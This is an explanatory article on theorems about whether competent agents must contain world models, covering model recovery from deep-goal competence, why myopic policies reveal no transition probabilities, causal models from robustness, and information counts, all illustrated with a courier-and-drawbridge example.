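# What narrow or single-step competence shows about an agent's world model

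## Agents, goals and world models

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an approximation of how an environment responds to actions, which a system can use to predict what an action will do. Engineers build some systems around such a model, with one component that predicts the next situation and another that uses those predictions to plan. Other systems, called model-free, learn only which action to take in each situation. An observer sees only a system's actions and their results, not how the system arrives at them, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a model-free system ends up with a model anyway. How much, then, can an observer conclude about an agent's knowledge of its environment from the tasks it does well?

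Suppose two couriers in the same city both deliver the hospital's parcels on time. One has driven the same route from the depot to the hospital every morning for years. The other can get from any address to any other, using whatever roads the dispatcher names. The first courier may know the whole city, but her deliveries don't prove it, because she could make them just as well with a memorised list of turns. If the second courier made enough varied deliveries, a dispatcher who had never seen a map of the city could draw one from that courier's choices.

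People have argued for decades about whether an agent needs a model of the world to act well. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, the classical statement that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent that keeps looking at it needs no internal copy. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made the dispute more precise by requiring a model to predict what happens next. They object that under Conant and Ashby's argument, even a rule that takes the same action in every situation would count as a "model".

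### States, actions and goals

The setting is a controlled Markov process. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a courier, it could be the junction where the van is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Suppose a left turn at the market leads over a drawbridge to an island, and the bridge is down 30 per cent of the time. When it is up, the van goes along the quay instead. Then P(island | market, left) is 0.3 and P(quay | market, left) is 0.7. The city's transition function gives these probabilities for every turn at every junction.

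Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of estimates of those numbers that stays within a stated error of the true ones. This is stricter than some other uses of the term. Researchers who look inside neural networks sometimes call a record of the present state a world model, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. A courier who always knows where she is, but has no idea where a turn would take her, has no world model in the stricter sense.

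A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. In a goal-conditioned agent, the policy also takes the goal as an input, so the same van at the same junction can turn left for one address and right for another. An observer can therefore keep the junction fixed, change the goal, and watch whether the turn changes.

A sub-goal may have to hold now, at the next step, or eventually, and a goal may require an agent to achieve several sub-goals in order. "Eventually turn left at the market, arrive next on the island, eventually return to the depot" is a sequence of three sub-goals. If the warden sends the van along the quay instead of to the island, the whole sequence fails. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, and its depth is then the depth of the longest one. "Eventually reach the airport"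 has depth 1 even if the drive takes sixty turns, because depth counts sub-goals rather than distance.

The last definition is the failure rate, δ. Real agents are rarely optimal, so Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible one and let its chance of success fall short by at most a proportion δ on any of the goals in question. If the best possible courier would complete some delivery with probability 0.9, a courier with δ = 0.1 must complete it with probability at least 0.81. The standard is relative, so a courier is not penalized for a low success rate that is due only to the drawbridge usually being up. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, while δ = 1 guarantees nothing about how well the agent performs.

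### Myopic and narrow competence

An agent's competence can be limited to short time horizons or to a narrow range of tasks, and these two limits have different consequences for what the agent must know.

An agent is myopic when the guarantee on its competence covers only outcomes that follow immediately from its next action. An example is a courier who, at any junction in the city and for any set of neighbouring junctions the dispatcher names, takes the turn most likely to put the van in that set at once. She needs to know only which turn is best for each request, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove in their single-step theorem that even a perfect record of such choices puts no bound on any transition probability.

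Narrow competence is success established only for a limited set of goals, states or conditions. The courier with the hospital route is narrow without being myopic. Her route may require forty turns in the right order, which is a deep goal. But an observer can't infer from her success what she knows about the streets she never enters, or about her own streets on mornings when the usual road is shut.

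Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the recovery result for average rather than worst-case performance and finds both limits. Purely myopic goals do not require an accurate model, however many of them there are. No theorem of this type can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test, and longer goals would not change this if they were confined to the same part of the environment.

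A narrow agent may still have to know something about its environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct families of goals for which the best achievable chance of success depends only on one transition probability. If an agent is competent at such a family up to depth n, its behaviour determines an estimate of that probability. For small δ, the estimate's error has one part that shrinks like 1/n and another proportional to δ. The agent is therefore guaranteed only a partial world model, which is accurate for some transitions but may be badly wrong about the rest. Success at myopic goals does not guarantee even one accurate entry.

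### The model recovery theorem

Now take an agent limited in neither way. The model recovery theorem, Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, supposes that its failure rate is at most δ, with δ below 1, on every goal up to some depth n greater than 1. The environment must be finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent, with every state reachable from every other. Then the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

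|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The left side is the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities of one transition, such as the left turn at the market that ends on the island. On the right, P(1 − P) is the variance of a single yes-or-no trial with probability P. It is largest at P = 0.5 and zero when P is 0 or 1. The factor 1 − δ is the lowest fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent reaches, so a less reliable agent gives a looser bound.

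The 2 and the n − 1 arise because the proof uses repeated trials of the same transition. Each trial takes two sub-goals (get to the market and turn left; arrive on the island, or fail to), and an opening move takes one more, so N trials make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. In terms of N, the bound is √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))), which for a perfect agent (δ = 0) is the ordinary standard error of a frequency estimated from N trials. Someone who wants to know P therefore learns about as much from an agent's competence at a goal that involves N left turns at the market as from watching N left turns there.

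The formula implies that, for any δ below 1, a large enough n can make the error arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs ten times as many trials as a perfect agent to get the same bound. At n = 1 the denominator is zero and the formula gives no bound, which is why Richens and colleagues had to treat myopic agents separately.

### How the choice of a goal reveals a probability

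A toy environment from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates the idea behind the proof. Five positions lie in a row. Left and right moves each have their own probability of success, and a failed move leaves the agent where it is. From either end, another successful move in the same direction returns the agent to the middle. An agent starts in the middle, and its goal is to reach either end and then land in the middle on the very next step. It will eventually reach an end whichever direction it chooses, so its chance of success is the chance that the final move works. If an optimal agent heads left, an observer learns that left moves are at least as reliable as right moves, but not how reliable either is.

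To estimate P itself, Richens and colleagues replace one side of the comparison with an adjustable threshold, k. The agent faces an either-or goal about N trials of a single transition, here N left turns at the market. One alternative is that the van reaches the island at most k times, and the other is that it does so more than k times. The agent's first action, before any trial, commits it to one alternative. For example, a left turn out of the depot could commit it to "at most k" and a right turn to "more than k". The agent must then carry out the same N trials in either case, and it cannot influence how often the bridge is down, so only the first decision matters, and the better choice depends on P alone. When k is small, "more than k" is the safer commitment. As the observer raises k, "at most k" becomes likelier, and at some value k* a competent agent switches to it. An optimal agent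 switches at the median number of successes in N trials, which is within one of N × P, so k*/N is an estimate of P.

With ten trials, a goal of depth 21, and P = 0.3, the chances work out as follows.

| k | At most k crossings in ten | More than k crossings in ten | Optimal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
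| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

The switch comes at k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have produced the same switch. For a perfect agent at this depth, the theorem guarantees only an error below 0.145. With a hundred trials, that bound falls to 0.046. (For nearly optimal agents and many trials, Richens and colleagues use a slightly different estimate, (k* − 1/2)/N, which would give 0.25 here.)

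An imperfect agent can still switch at the same point as the optimal one. An agent can commit to "at most 2" only if its failure rate δ is about 0.38 or more, because that choice has at best a 0.38 chance of success when 0.62 was available. An agent with a lower failure rate must switch at 3, as the optimal agent does. At δ = 0.4, the agent may switch at 2 or 3, so the estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3.

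These either-or goals are long to write out, since "at most three crossings in ten" covers 176 different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives suffice, in which either the transition happens a given number of times in a row or it fails a given number of times in a row. If P = 0.3, an optimal agent choosing between one crossing and a run of failures will choose three failures in a row (probability 0.34) but not four (0.24). Those two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32, using goals no deeper than nine.

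### What "contains" means here

When Richens and colleagues write that general agents contain world models, they mean that the information can be recovered from the policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes this as reading the model off by querying the map from tasks to behaviour at different inputs. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes explicit that the observer needs access to the policy and must also know that it performs well. A switch at k* = 3 is evidence about the drawbridge only because the agent is good at such bets rather than picking at random.

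The theorem does not show that the agent plans with the model. Richens and colleagues say so explicitly, and they also disclaim any deeper claim about what the agent knows. A machine could look up each move in an enormous table, worked out by somebody else, that lists the right action for every goal and every history. The machine would never predict anything, but the theorem would still apply to it because the table's entries jointly fix the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not show where the information is inside the machine. A neural network computes its policy from its internal activations, so the information must be present in them in some form, but the recovery method uses only the network's choices.

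The result also differs from older theorems of decision theory, such as Savage's, which take an agent with consistent preferences and assign it beliefs that would explain those preferences. One can fit such beliefs to a policy that acts at random, and they need not resemble the world. Richens and colleagues start from success in the actual environment, so they recover the environment's own probabilities.

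Competence at deep goals is evidence of an accurate world model, but failure at them is not evidence that the model is inaccurate. An agent may have learned an accurate model and still fail at deep goals because it plans badly, and the recovery method could then miss what it has learned. For example, a courier might know exactly how often the bridge is down but miscalculate the odds over ten crossings. She would give the dispatcher poor answers, and the map the dispatcher built from them would be less accurate than her own.

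## Why single-step competence need not involve a world model

The model recovery theorem gives no bound at a goal depth of 1. This could mean that agents who act only for immediate results don't need a world model, or only that the proof is too weak to establish that they have one. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a separate result, the single-step theorem, which shows that these agents can do without a model.

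### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about optimal myopic agents. For every starting state and every set of target states, such an agent takes an action with the highest chance of reaching that set at the next step. The theorem assumes that the environment meets the same conditions as in the model recovery theorem and offers at least two actions.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy puts no bound on any transition probability. If an observer derives a guarantee of the form |P̂ − P| ≤ ε from the policy, then ε must be 1, and that guarantee is empty because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. (An observer who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but she can do that without watching the agent at all.)

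The proof first reduces every myopic goal to a set Y of target states. A goal may offer alternatives, such as "next on the island, or next on the quay", but they all apply to the next step, so they merge into one set. A goal may also require a particular action in the next state, but the agent chooses that action itself, so this adds no difficulty. The probability that an action achieves the goal is therefore the sum of that action's transition probabilities to the states in Y.

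An engineer could build an optimal myopic agent from a table with one entry for each pair of a state and a target set, giving the action with the largest sum. A city with 20 junctions has just over a million target sets, so its table would have about 21 million entries. But each entry is only the name of an action, not a probability. The agent chooses its moves by looking them up in this table, so its policy can't reveal anything that the table doesn't contain.

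The table fits any value of any transition probability. Suppose wardens at each junction send the van on with fixed probabilities, whichever turn the driver chooses. Every turn then has the same chance of achieving any given target set, so every turn is optimal and whatever the table lists is correct. This is true whatever probabilities the wardens use, so the same table would describe an optimal agent whether the van goes from the market to the island always, never or 30 per cent of the time. An observer who has only the table, and knows that the agent using it is optimal, can't rule out any of these cities.

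The argument holds for any table, even one filled in at random, so an observer can learn no more from a near-optimal myopic agent than from an optimal one.

### The objection about ties

One might object that this proof relies on an unrealistic city, where steering has no effect and so every agent is optimal. In a real city some turns are better than others, and choices between them ought to carry some information. Nayebi excludes the unrealistic case from his own recovery theorem by assuming that actions sometimes influence what happens next. If an observer knows that each of the agent's choices is strictly better than the alternatives, do those choices narrow down the probabilities?

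They don't, as a small example shows. The van is at a junction, and the driver can take turn a or turn b. Either turn may lead to the hospital, the station or the harbour, depending on the city. In one possible city, the probabilities of reaching the three places, in that order, are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for turn a and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for turn b. In another city they are (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) for turn a and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for turn b, and in a third they are (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). The table gives the chance of success for each target set, with turn a before the slash and turn b after it. It leaves out the empty set and the set of all three places, because the chance of success is always 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

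| Target set | City where a reaches the hospital 70% of the time | City where a reaches it 2% of the time | City where a reaches it 99% of the time | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.02 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.97 | a |
| Station | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.49 / 0.5 | 0.005 / 0.015 | b |
| Harbour | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.49 / 0.5 | 0.005 / 0.015 | b |
| Hospital or station | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.51 / 0.5 | 0.995 / 0.985 | a |
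| Hospital or harbour | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.51 / 0.5 | 0.995 / 0.985 | a |
| Station or harbour | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.98 / 1 | 0.01 / 0.03 | b |

In every row, the same turn is best in all three cities, with no ties. An observer with the complete list of choices therefore can't tell whether turn a almost always leads to the hospital or almost never does.

Each choice depends only on which turn has the larger chance of success, not on how large either chance is. Subtracting b's probabilities from a's gives (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) in the 70 per cent city and (0.02, −0.01, −0.01) in the other two. The best turn for a target set depends on the sign of the sum of its members' differences, and for every target set that sign is the same in all three cities.

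One can build a city like this for any chance p above zero that turn a leads to the hospital. When a doesn't lead there, it is equally likely to lead to the station or the harbour. Turn b is slightly less likely than a to lead to the hospital, and the difference is split equally between the other two places. All six choices stay as they are in the table. The observer therefore learns only that p isn't zero, since a could not otherwise be better than b at reaching the hospital.

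The policy does reveal an order, in which turn a is better than turn b for reaching the hospital and worse for reaching the station or the harbour. The six choices amount to only three facts, because a turn that is better for reaching some set of places must be worse for reaching the rest.

The same construction works for any number of states and actions. In any city where all the agent's choices are strict, the wardens could ignore the driver 99 per cent of the time and send the van on according to a lottery of their own, with everything working as before the other 1 per cent of the time. The lottery adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching a given target set, so the best action is still the best and no ties appear. But the transition probabilities now come almost entirely from the lottery, which could be anything. If the wardens ignore the driver often enough, any single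 transition can be given any probability between 0 and 1.

The model recovery theorem also applies to the strange city. Even if the driver's turns have no effect on where the van goes, she can still commit at the depot to "at most k" or "more than k" arrivals on the island in N trials. Which commitment is better depends on how often the wardens send the van to the island, so her choices reveal that probability. The two theorems reach different conclusions because they consider different goals, not because of the kind of city.

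A next-step goal compares different actions on the same outcome, such as whether a left or a right turn is more likely to put the van on the island. A commitment compares different outcomes of the same action, such as whether a left turn is more likely to reach the island or miss it. Even with a single trial, the answer to this second question shows whether P(island | market, left) is above or below one half. No next-step goal can show this. For example, if a dispatcher asks a courier to avoid the island, the courier can take another turn, and that choice doesn't reveal how often a left turn would have missed it.

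### Need not is weaker than does not

*General agents need world models*, a poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same results, sums up the single-step theorem as showing that myopic agents do not need to learn world models. This claim is about what success requires, so it leaves open whether myopic agents have world models.

A courier could learn which turn is best by counting where each one leads. In the city where turn a reaches the hospital 2 per cent of the time, she must distinguish a's 0.51 probability of reaching "hospital or station" from b's 0.5. She needs roughly 20,000 trials of each turn before a difference that small is twice its standard error, and by then she will also have measured both probabilities to within about a percentage point. She could then discard the counts, keep only the list of best turns, and perform just as well. The theorem shows that this is possible,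 but not whether a learner would do it. Myopic success therefore does not imply that an agent has a model, but the theorem gives no reason to infer that a model is absent.

It also applies only to agents that choose actions. Networks that learn to output a probability for every possible next word differ, because their training penalizes wrong probabilities as well as wrong choices.

### Goals with no deadline

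The single-step theorem covers only goals that must be met at the next step. But "eventually reach the airport" also has depth 1, however long the drive. Without a deadline, such a goal requires even less knowledge of the environment than a next-step goal does.

Before their main proof, Richens and colleagues show that in a finite, connected environment, a fixed rule that looks only at the present state can reach any chosen state with probability 1. We can build the rule for reaching the airport by working backwards. We first mark every junction with a turn that might lead straight to the airport, then every junction with a turn that might lead to a marked one, and continue until every junction is marked. At each junction, the driver takes the turn for which we marked it. If the wardens send her off course, she follows the same rule from wherever she ends up. Each attempt has some chance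 of success and she can keep trying, so she eventually arrives. She needs to know where each turn can lead, but not how often it leads there.

Even a driver who picks every turn at random reaches the airport with probability 1. In a city with m junctions, some sequence of at most m − 1 turns could always take her there. From any junction, the probability that she chooses such a sequence and the van goes the right way each time is at least some small ε > 0. The chance that she fails in j successive attempts is therefore at most (1 − ε)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows.

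Random driving can be very slow. Suppose the depot is at one end of a straight road and the airport is sixty blocks away at the other end. If the driver goes forward or back with equal probability at each junction, she will take 3,600 moves on average instead of 60. But the goal sets no deadline, so the delay doesn't count against her, and her failure rate is 0. (Richens and colleagues consider only agents that do not randomize. Such an agent can get the same result by working through a fixed list in which every finite string of turns appears infinitely often.)

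The last kind of depth-1 goal must be satisfied now, so the agent only has to pick a suitable action in its present state. Combining these goals as alternatives doesn't require the agent to know more. If one alternative is to reach some state eventually, the agent can always succeed by choosing it. An agent can therefore be optimal at every depth-1 goal while knowing only which action is best for each next-step target, without knowing any of the probabilities.

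This depends on the city being connected. If a one-way street leads into a yard with no exit, a random driver may get stuck there and never reach the airport. It also depends on the goal ending with the arrival. If the driver had to reach either the station or the harbour and then be at the depot on her next move, her choice between the two could matter.

### Bets with known odds

Single-step choices can sometimes reveal the probabilities an agent assigns to events. Suppose a dispatcher offers a courier a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the drawbridge is down at noon, and the second if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If there are 20 red balls she picks the bridge, and if there are 40 she picks the urn. The dispatcher can find the point where she switches by changing the number of red balls and halving the remaining range each time. This takes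 about seven questions, each a single decision that requires no planning ahead, and it tells him her probability for the bridge to within one part in a hundred.

The dispatcher can use the urn as a scale because he already knows its odds. In the three-outcome example, the courier compared turn a only with turn b, and the observer didn't know the odds of either. Suppose the observer had known that another turn, c, reached the hospital exactly 60 per cent of the time. If the courier then chose a over c for the hospital, the observer would know that a reaches it at least 60 per cent of the time. With enough turns like c, the observer could measure how often a reaches the hospital from next-step choices alone.

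Leonard Savage built a general theory on comparisons of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theorem, an agent ranks all possible acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. "Win £100 if the bridge is down and nothing otherwise" is one act, and "win £100 if it is up" is another. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, exactly one probability distribution, together with a utility function, explains it as a preference for higher expected utility. One of the axioms requires that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses. These events serve as the scale for measuring the agent's probabilities, so Savage didn't need to assume that urns with known odds exist.

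Representation theorems such as Savage's usually concern one-step choices, as Richens and colleagues point out. Savage gets exact probabilities from such choices, while the single-step theorem gets none, because Savage's agent compares far more options. It ranks every act anyone could describe, including bets for and against an event, whereas a myopic policy gives only the top choice among the actions the environment offers.

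Nayebi assumes that the agent succeeds at bets, not that its preferences are consistent, so his results concern the real probabilities and not just the agent's beliefs. The agent may not see the whole state. Before a given sequence of actions begins, it bets for or against an event that may follow. Nayebi first proves that success at such bets is not enough in general to determine the probabilities. He constructs two environments in which some events have different probabilities, but the best bet on every event is the same in both and is never a tie. This also answers the objection about ties in his setting.

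Suppose, for example, that before the shift someone put a sealed envelope in the courier's van, with a note inside that reads either "hospital" or "station". Her best bet is "hospital" whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.9. Asking for longer sequences of actions doesn't reveal more either, because opening the envelope again gives the same answer.

Nayebi then adds lotteries with known odds, which play the part of the urn. For each event, the agent chooses between betting on it and taking a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ, for K evenly spaced values of λ. The estimate of the event's probability is the proportion of these lotteries that the agent turns down in favour of the event. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent facing an event of probability 0.3 turns down the three smallest, which gives an estimate of 3/10. Nayebi proves that the average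 squared error is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is the agent's average proportional shortfall on these choices. For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, that corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05. With only one lottery the figure is 0.5, which is no better than knowing which side of one half the probability lies on.

The long goals in the model recovery theorem are a substitute for the urn. One-step choices are enough when the observer has a lottery with known odds, but an environment may not offer one. If the agent can repeat a transition many times, the observer can instead ask whether it will succeed more than k times in N trials, and vary k just as the dispatcher varied the number of red balls.

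### One decision under many announced changes

A single decision can reveal even more if the agent has to make it well under many different conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that can do this must have learned the causal structure of its environment.

A causal Bayesian network represents the environment. It consists of a set of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network records which things tend to occur together and also predicts the effect of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside. The agent observes some or none of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An observer who wants to recover the network knows the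 payoffs and the agent's decisions, but not the arrows or the probabilities.

Suppose a courier has to load her van each morning before she can see the harbour. Parcels for the island earn her £10 if the drawbridge is down and nothing if it is up. Parcels for the town earn her £4 either way. When the water is high, ships can pass and the wardens raise the bridge more often. The observer doesn't know this and has to find it out from what she loads.

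The theorem assumes first that the decision does not affect anything else that determines the payoff. The van example meets this assumption because loading the van doesn't move the bridge. Classifying images and forecasting the weather also meet it, but driving through the city does not, because each turn changes where the van is. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment. This would not hold if town parcels paid £11, because she should then load them every day, and she could do so without knowing anything about the harbour.

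The agent must cope with what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change the value of a variable by a rule that takes no account of the other variables. For instance, the harbour master might hold the water high, or lock the bridge in its lowered position. Describing such a change doesn't require knowing which variables affect which. The theorem also includes mixtures of these changes at stated odds, such as "with probability q the harbour master holds the water high, and otherwise he locks the bridge down". The agent is told about the change before it decides, but it cannot practise under the new conditions. Unannounced changes would be harder to cope with, so handling them would require at least the same knowledge.

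Suppose the courier always loads whichever parcels earn her more on average. When the harbour master announces that he will hold the water high, she loads for the town. The observer can infer only that the bridge would be down less than 40 per cent of the time, because above that figure island parcels would earn more. Let r be the exact probability that the bridge is down when the water is held high. To find r, the observer needs to see what she loads under mixtures, where the harbour master holds the water high with probability q and otherwise locks the bridge down. Island parcels then earn 10(qr + 1 − q) on average. She is indifferent between the two loads when this equals 4, which happens at q = 0.6/(1 − r). If the observer sees her switch at q = 0.75, he can solve for r and get 0.2.

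He can do the same with the water held low, and with the harbour left alone.

| Condition | Better load | Alternative in the mixture | Odds q at which she switches | Probability that the bridge is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water held high | town | bridge locked down | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Water held low | island | bridge locked up | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| No change | town | bridge locked down | 0.86 | 0.3 |

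The bridge is down 20 per cent of the time if someone holds the water high, and 70 per cent of the time if someone holds it low, so the water affects the bridge. If the two were related only because the season affected both, holding the water at either level would have made no difference to the bridge. The observer can also work out that the water is low 20 per cent of the time when nobody interferes, because only that proportion would leave the bridge down 30 per cent of the time overall. He now has the complete causal network, just from watching which parcels she loaded. If her earnings had also depended directly on the water, he could have tested whether the bridge affects the water by having the bridge held up or down.

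Richens and Everitt prove the general case in much the same way, working backwards from the payoff along each chain of causes. They conclude that an optimal agent's decisions, under all mixtures of local interventions, determine the arrows and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for "almost all" decision problems satisfying the two assumptions. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, as when a variable changes how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average. A change in that variable would never alter the best decision, so the decisions couldn't reveal it.

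An agent's decisions can determine an approximate causal model even if the agent isn't optimal. Its average payoff only has to stay within some fixed amount of the best possible, which is an absolute loss, unlike the proportional failure rate in the model recovery theorem. For small losses, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and because of this error the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered causal networks from the simulated agents' decisions.

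They also prove a converse. Anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions under all these changes, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. So for decisions of this kind, coping with the changes is equivalent to having the causal model.

Suppose a classifier learns only from examples of which features go with which labels. Such data usually fit equally well whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Without further assumptions, no training method can turn these data alone into a classifier that copes with every local change, because the data would have to determine the direction of causation. More examples of the same kind would not help.

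The theorem requires the agent to decide well under every mixture of local changes to every relevant variable, which no finite set of tests could establish. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still know part of the causal structure, but their theorem doesn't determine which part. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that alter the environment, but they have not proved it.

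Even so, the theorem shows that a longer horizon does not always require more knowledge. Suppose each state records both the water level and the position of the bridge. The transition function then gives the probability of every combination of the two at the next step. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can use it to plan optimally for goals of any depth. But the same probabilities are almost always compatible with the water moving the bridge and with the bridge moving the water. A courier who knew them perfectly could complete any series of deliveries in the city as it is, and still not know what to load when the harbour master announces that he will hold the water high. To load well after every such announcement, a courier must know which one moves the other, even if loading is the only decision the courier makes.

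An agent with a short horizon can therefore do without a model of its environment only if its choices and conditions are also limited. The single-step theorem assumes both limits. Its agent chooses only among the environment's actions, none of which has odds known to the observer, and the transition function never changes.

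## How much of the environment one objective, or a few, requires an agent to know

The model recovery theorem applies to agents that succeed at many deep goals, and the single-step theorem applies to agents that consider only their next move. Most agents built with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, fall between these cases because they maximize a single reward over many steps. To do that well, an agent must know something about its environment, and we can calculate how much.

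### Counting the bits in one policy

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair imagine an observer who knows only how many states and actions an environment has. The observer then learns which policy is optimal there for a given reward. The environment has n states and m actions, and each state carries a fixed reward, with at least two states carrying different ones. The agent sees which state it is in and always takes the same action there. Harwood and colleagues prove that the policy gives the observer exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the transition function. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

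A courier in a hypothetical city with 20 junctions, and five possible turns at each, earns a set amount for each junction she reaches. Specifying her best policy takes 20 × log₂ 5 bits, or about 46. The transition function covers 100 pairs of a junction and a turn. Each pair has 20 probabilities, one for each junction she could reach next, and 19 of them can vary freely because all 20 must add up to 1. That makes 1,900 free numbers. Even a rough map that gave each probability in whole percentage points could take about 7,200 bits, and the policy supplies less than 1 per cent of that.

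The proof treats every possible city as a point in a space of 1,900 dimensions, and the observer starts by regarding all points as equally likely. Each of the 5²⁰ policies (about 95 trillion) is optimal for the cities in some region of that space. If the regions have equal volumes and don't overlap, learning which policy is optimal cuts the space down to one part in 5²⁰, which is equivalent to halving it about 46.4 times.

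The volumes are equal because the names of the actions are arbitrary. Suppose the best policy in some city includes a left turn at the market. If left and right turns there swapped effects, the best policy would include a right turn there and stay the same everywhere else. This swap only reorders the coordinates of the space, so it can't change the volume of a region. A series of such swaps turns any policy into any other.

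Regions overlap only where two policies earn exactly the same. The difference between their earnings is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any two policies, a city where one earns more than the other. Ties still occur in cities where steering has no effect, but a city chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them.

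The count is the same whether the observer starts from a uniform distribution or any other prior that treats the actions as interchangeable. With other priors, the policy reveals at most n × log₂ m bits on average. For example, an observer who already suspects that right turns are usually best learns less from seeing the courier turn right. The result depends on the policy being optimal, using no randomness or memory, and being based on a full view of the state. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

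The number of bits does not depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Harwood and colleagues obtain the same figure for total reward over a fixed number of steps, for an infinite sum in which later rewards count for less, and for long-run average reward. The fixed-length result covers a single step, provided that the agent might start in any state. Otherwise, its choices in states where it never starts would not affect its reward. A courier therefore reveals 46 bits whether she cares only about her pay at the next junction or plans years ahead.

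### Why the bits bound no single probability

This is compatible with the single-step theorem, under which a myopic agent's choices put no bound on any transition probability, because information about a set of numbers need not limit any one of them.

Suppose a courier earns money only at the hospital. She can take turn a, which leads there with probability p_a, or turn b, which leads there with probability p_b. Otherwise, either turn leads to the station. At first, an observer regards every pair of probabilities as equally likely. When the courier takes turn a, he learns that p_a is greater than p_b, which excludes half of the pairs and so gives him one bit. His average estimate of p_a rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but p_a could be 0.01 as long as p_b is smaller. Of that one bit, about 0.28 concerns p_a alone, 0.28 concerns p_b alone, and the remaining 0.44 concerns how the two compare.

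With a single reward, a longer horizon does not change this, because the wardens' lottery from the previous section still works. Given any policy, suppose that all junctions use the same lottery, except that the turn listed in the policy very slightly raises the odds of reaching the best-paid junction. All junctions then offer almost the same future, so this small increase determines which turn is best, and the policy is optimal for almost any odds in the lottery.

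An observer can receive infinitely many bits and still have no bound. In the previous section's three cities, where turn a led to the hospital 70, 2 or 99 per cent of the time, the differences between the two turns' probabilities were always in the proportions 2 : −1 : −1. These proportions determine which turn is better for any scale of pay at the next stop. An observer who saw the courier's choices under every possible pay scale could work out the proportions exactly, but still couldn't tell whether turn a led to the hospital 2 or 99 per cent of the time.

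Harwood and colleagues note that a reward of their kind can't express a goal that demands a precise sequence of actions and states. The model recovery theorem uses such goals. A courier paid per junction, for example, never has to predict whether turning left at the market ten times will lead to the island more than three times.

### Models that need only predict value

The bits measure what an observer can learn from a policy. An engineer who wants an agent to plan with a model must instead decide what the model has to get right. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that this depends on the calculations the agent will do with the model.

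Many planning methods work with a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state under some policy π, counting later rewards for less. To compute it, they start with a rough guess v and improve it by repeating one step,

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

The new value of state s is the expected immediate reward r plus γ times the expected value of the next state S′, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A is the action the policy chooses. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this step gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets and in every state.

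For example, a left turn at the market leads to the island with probability 0.3 and to the quay with probability 0.7. If v gives the island a value of 10 and the quay 4, the next stop has an expected value of 5.8. A model in which the left turn always takes the van to the depot is badly wrong, but if v also gives the depot a value of 5.8, that model produces the same expected value and works as well as the true model for this function. A second function that gives the quay a value of 10 and the other two places 0 rules out the false model, because the true expected value is 7 and the false model gives 0.

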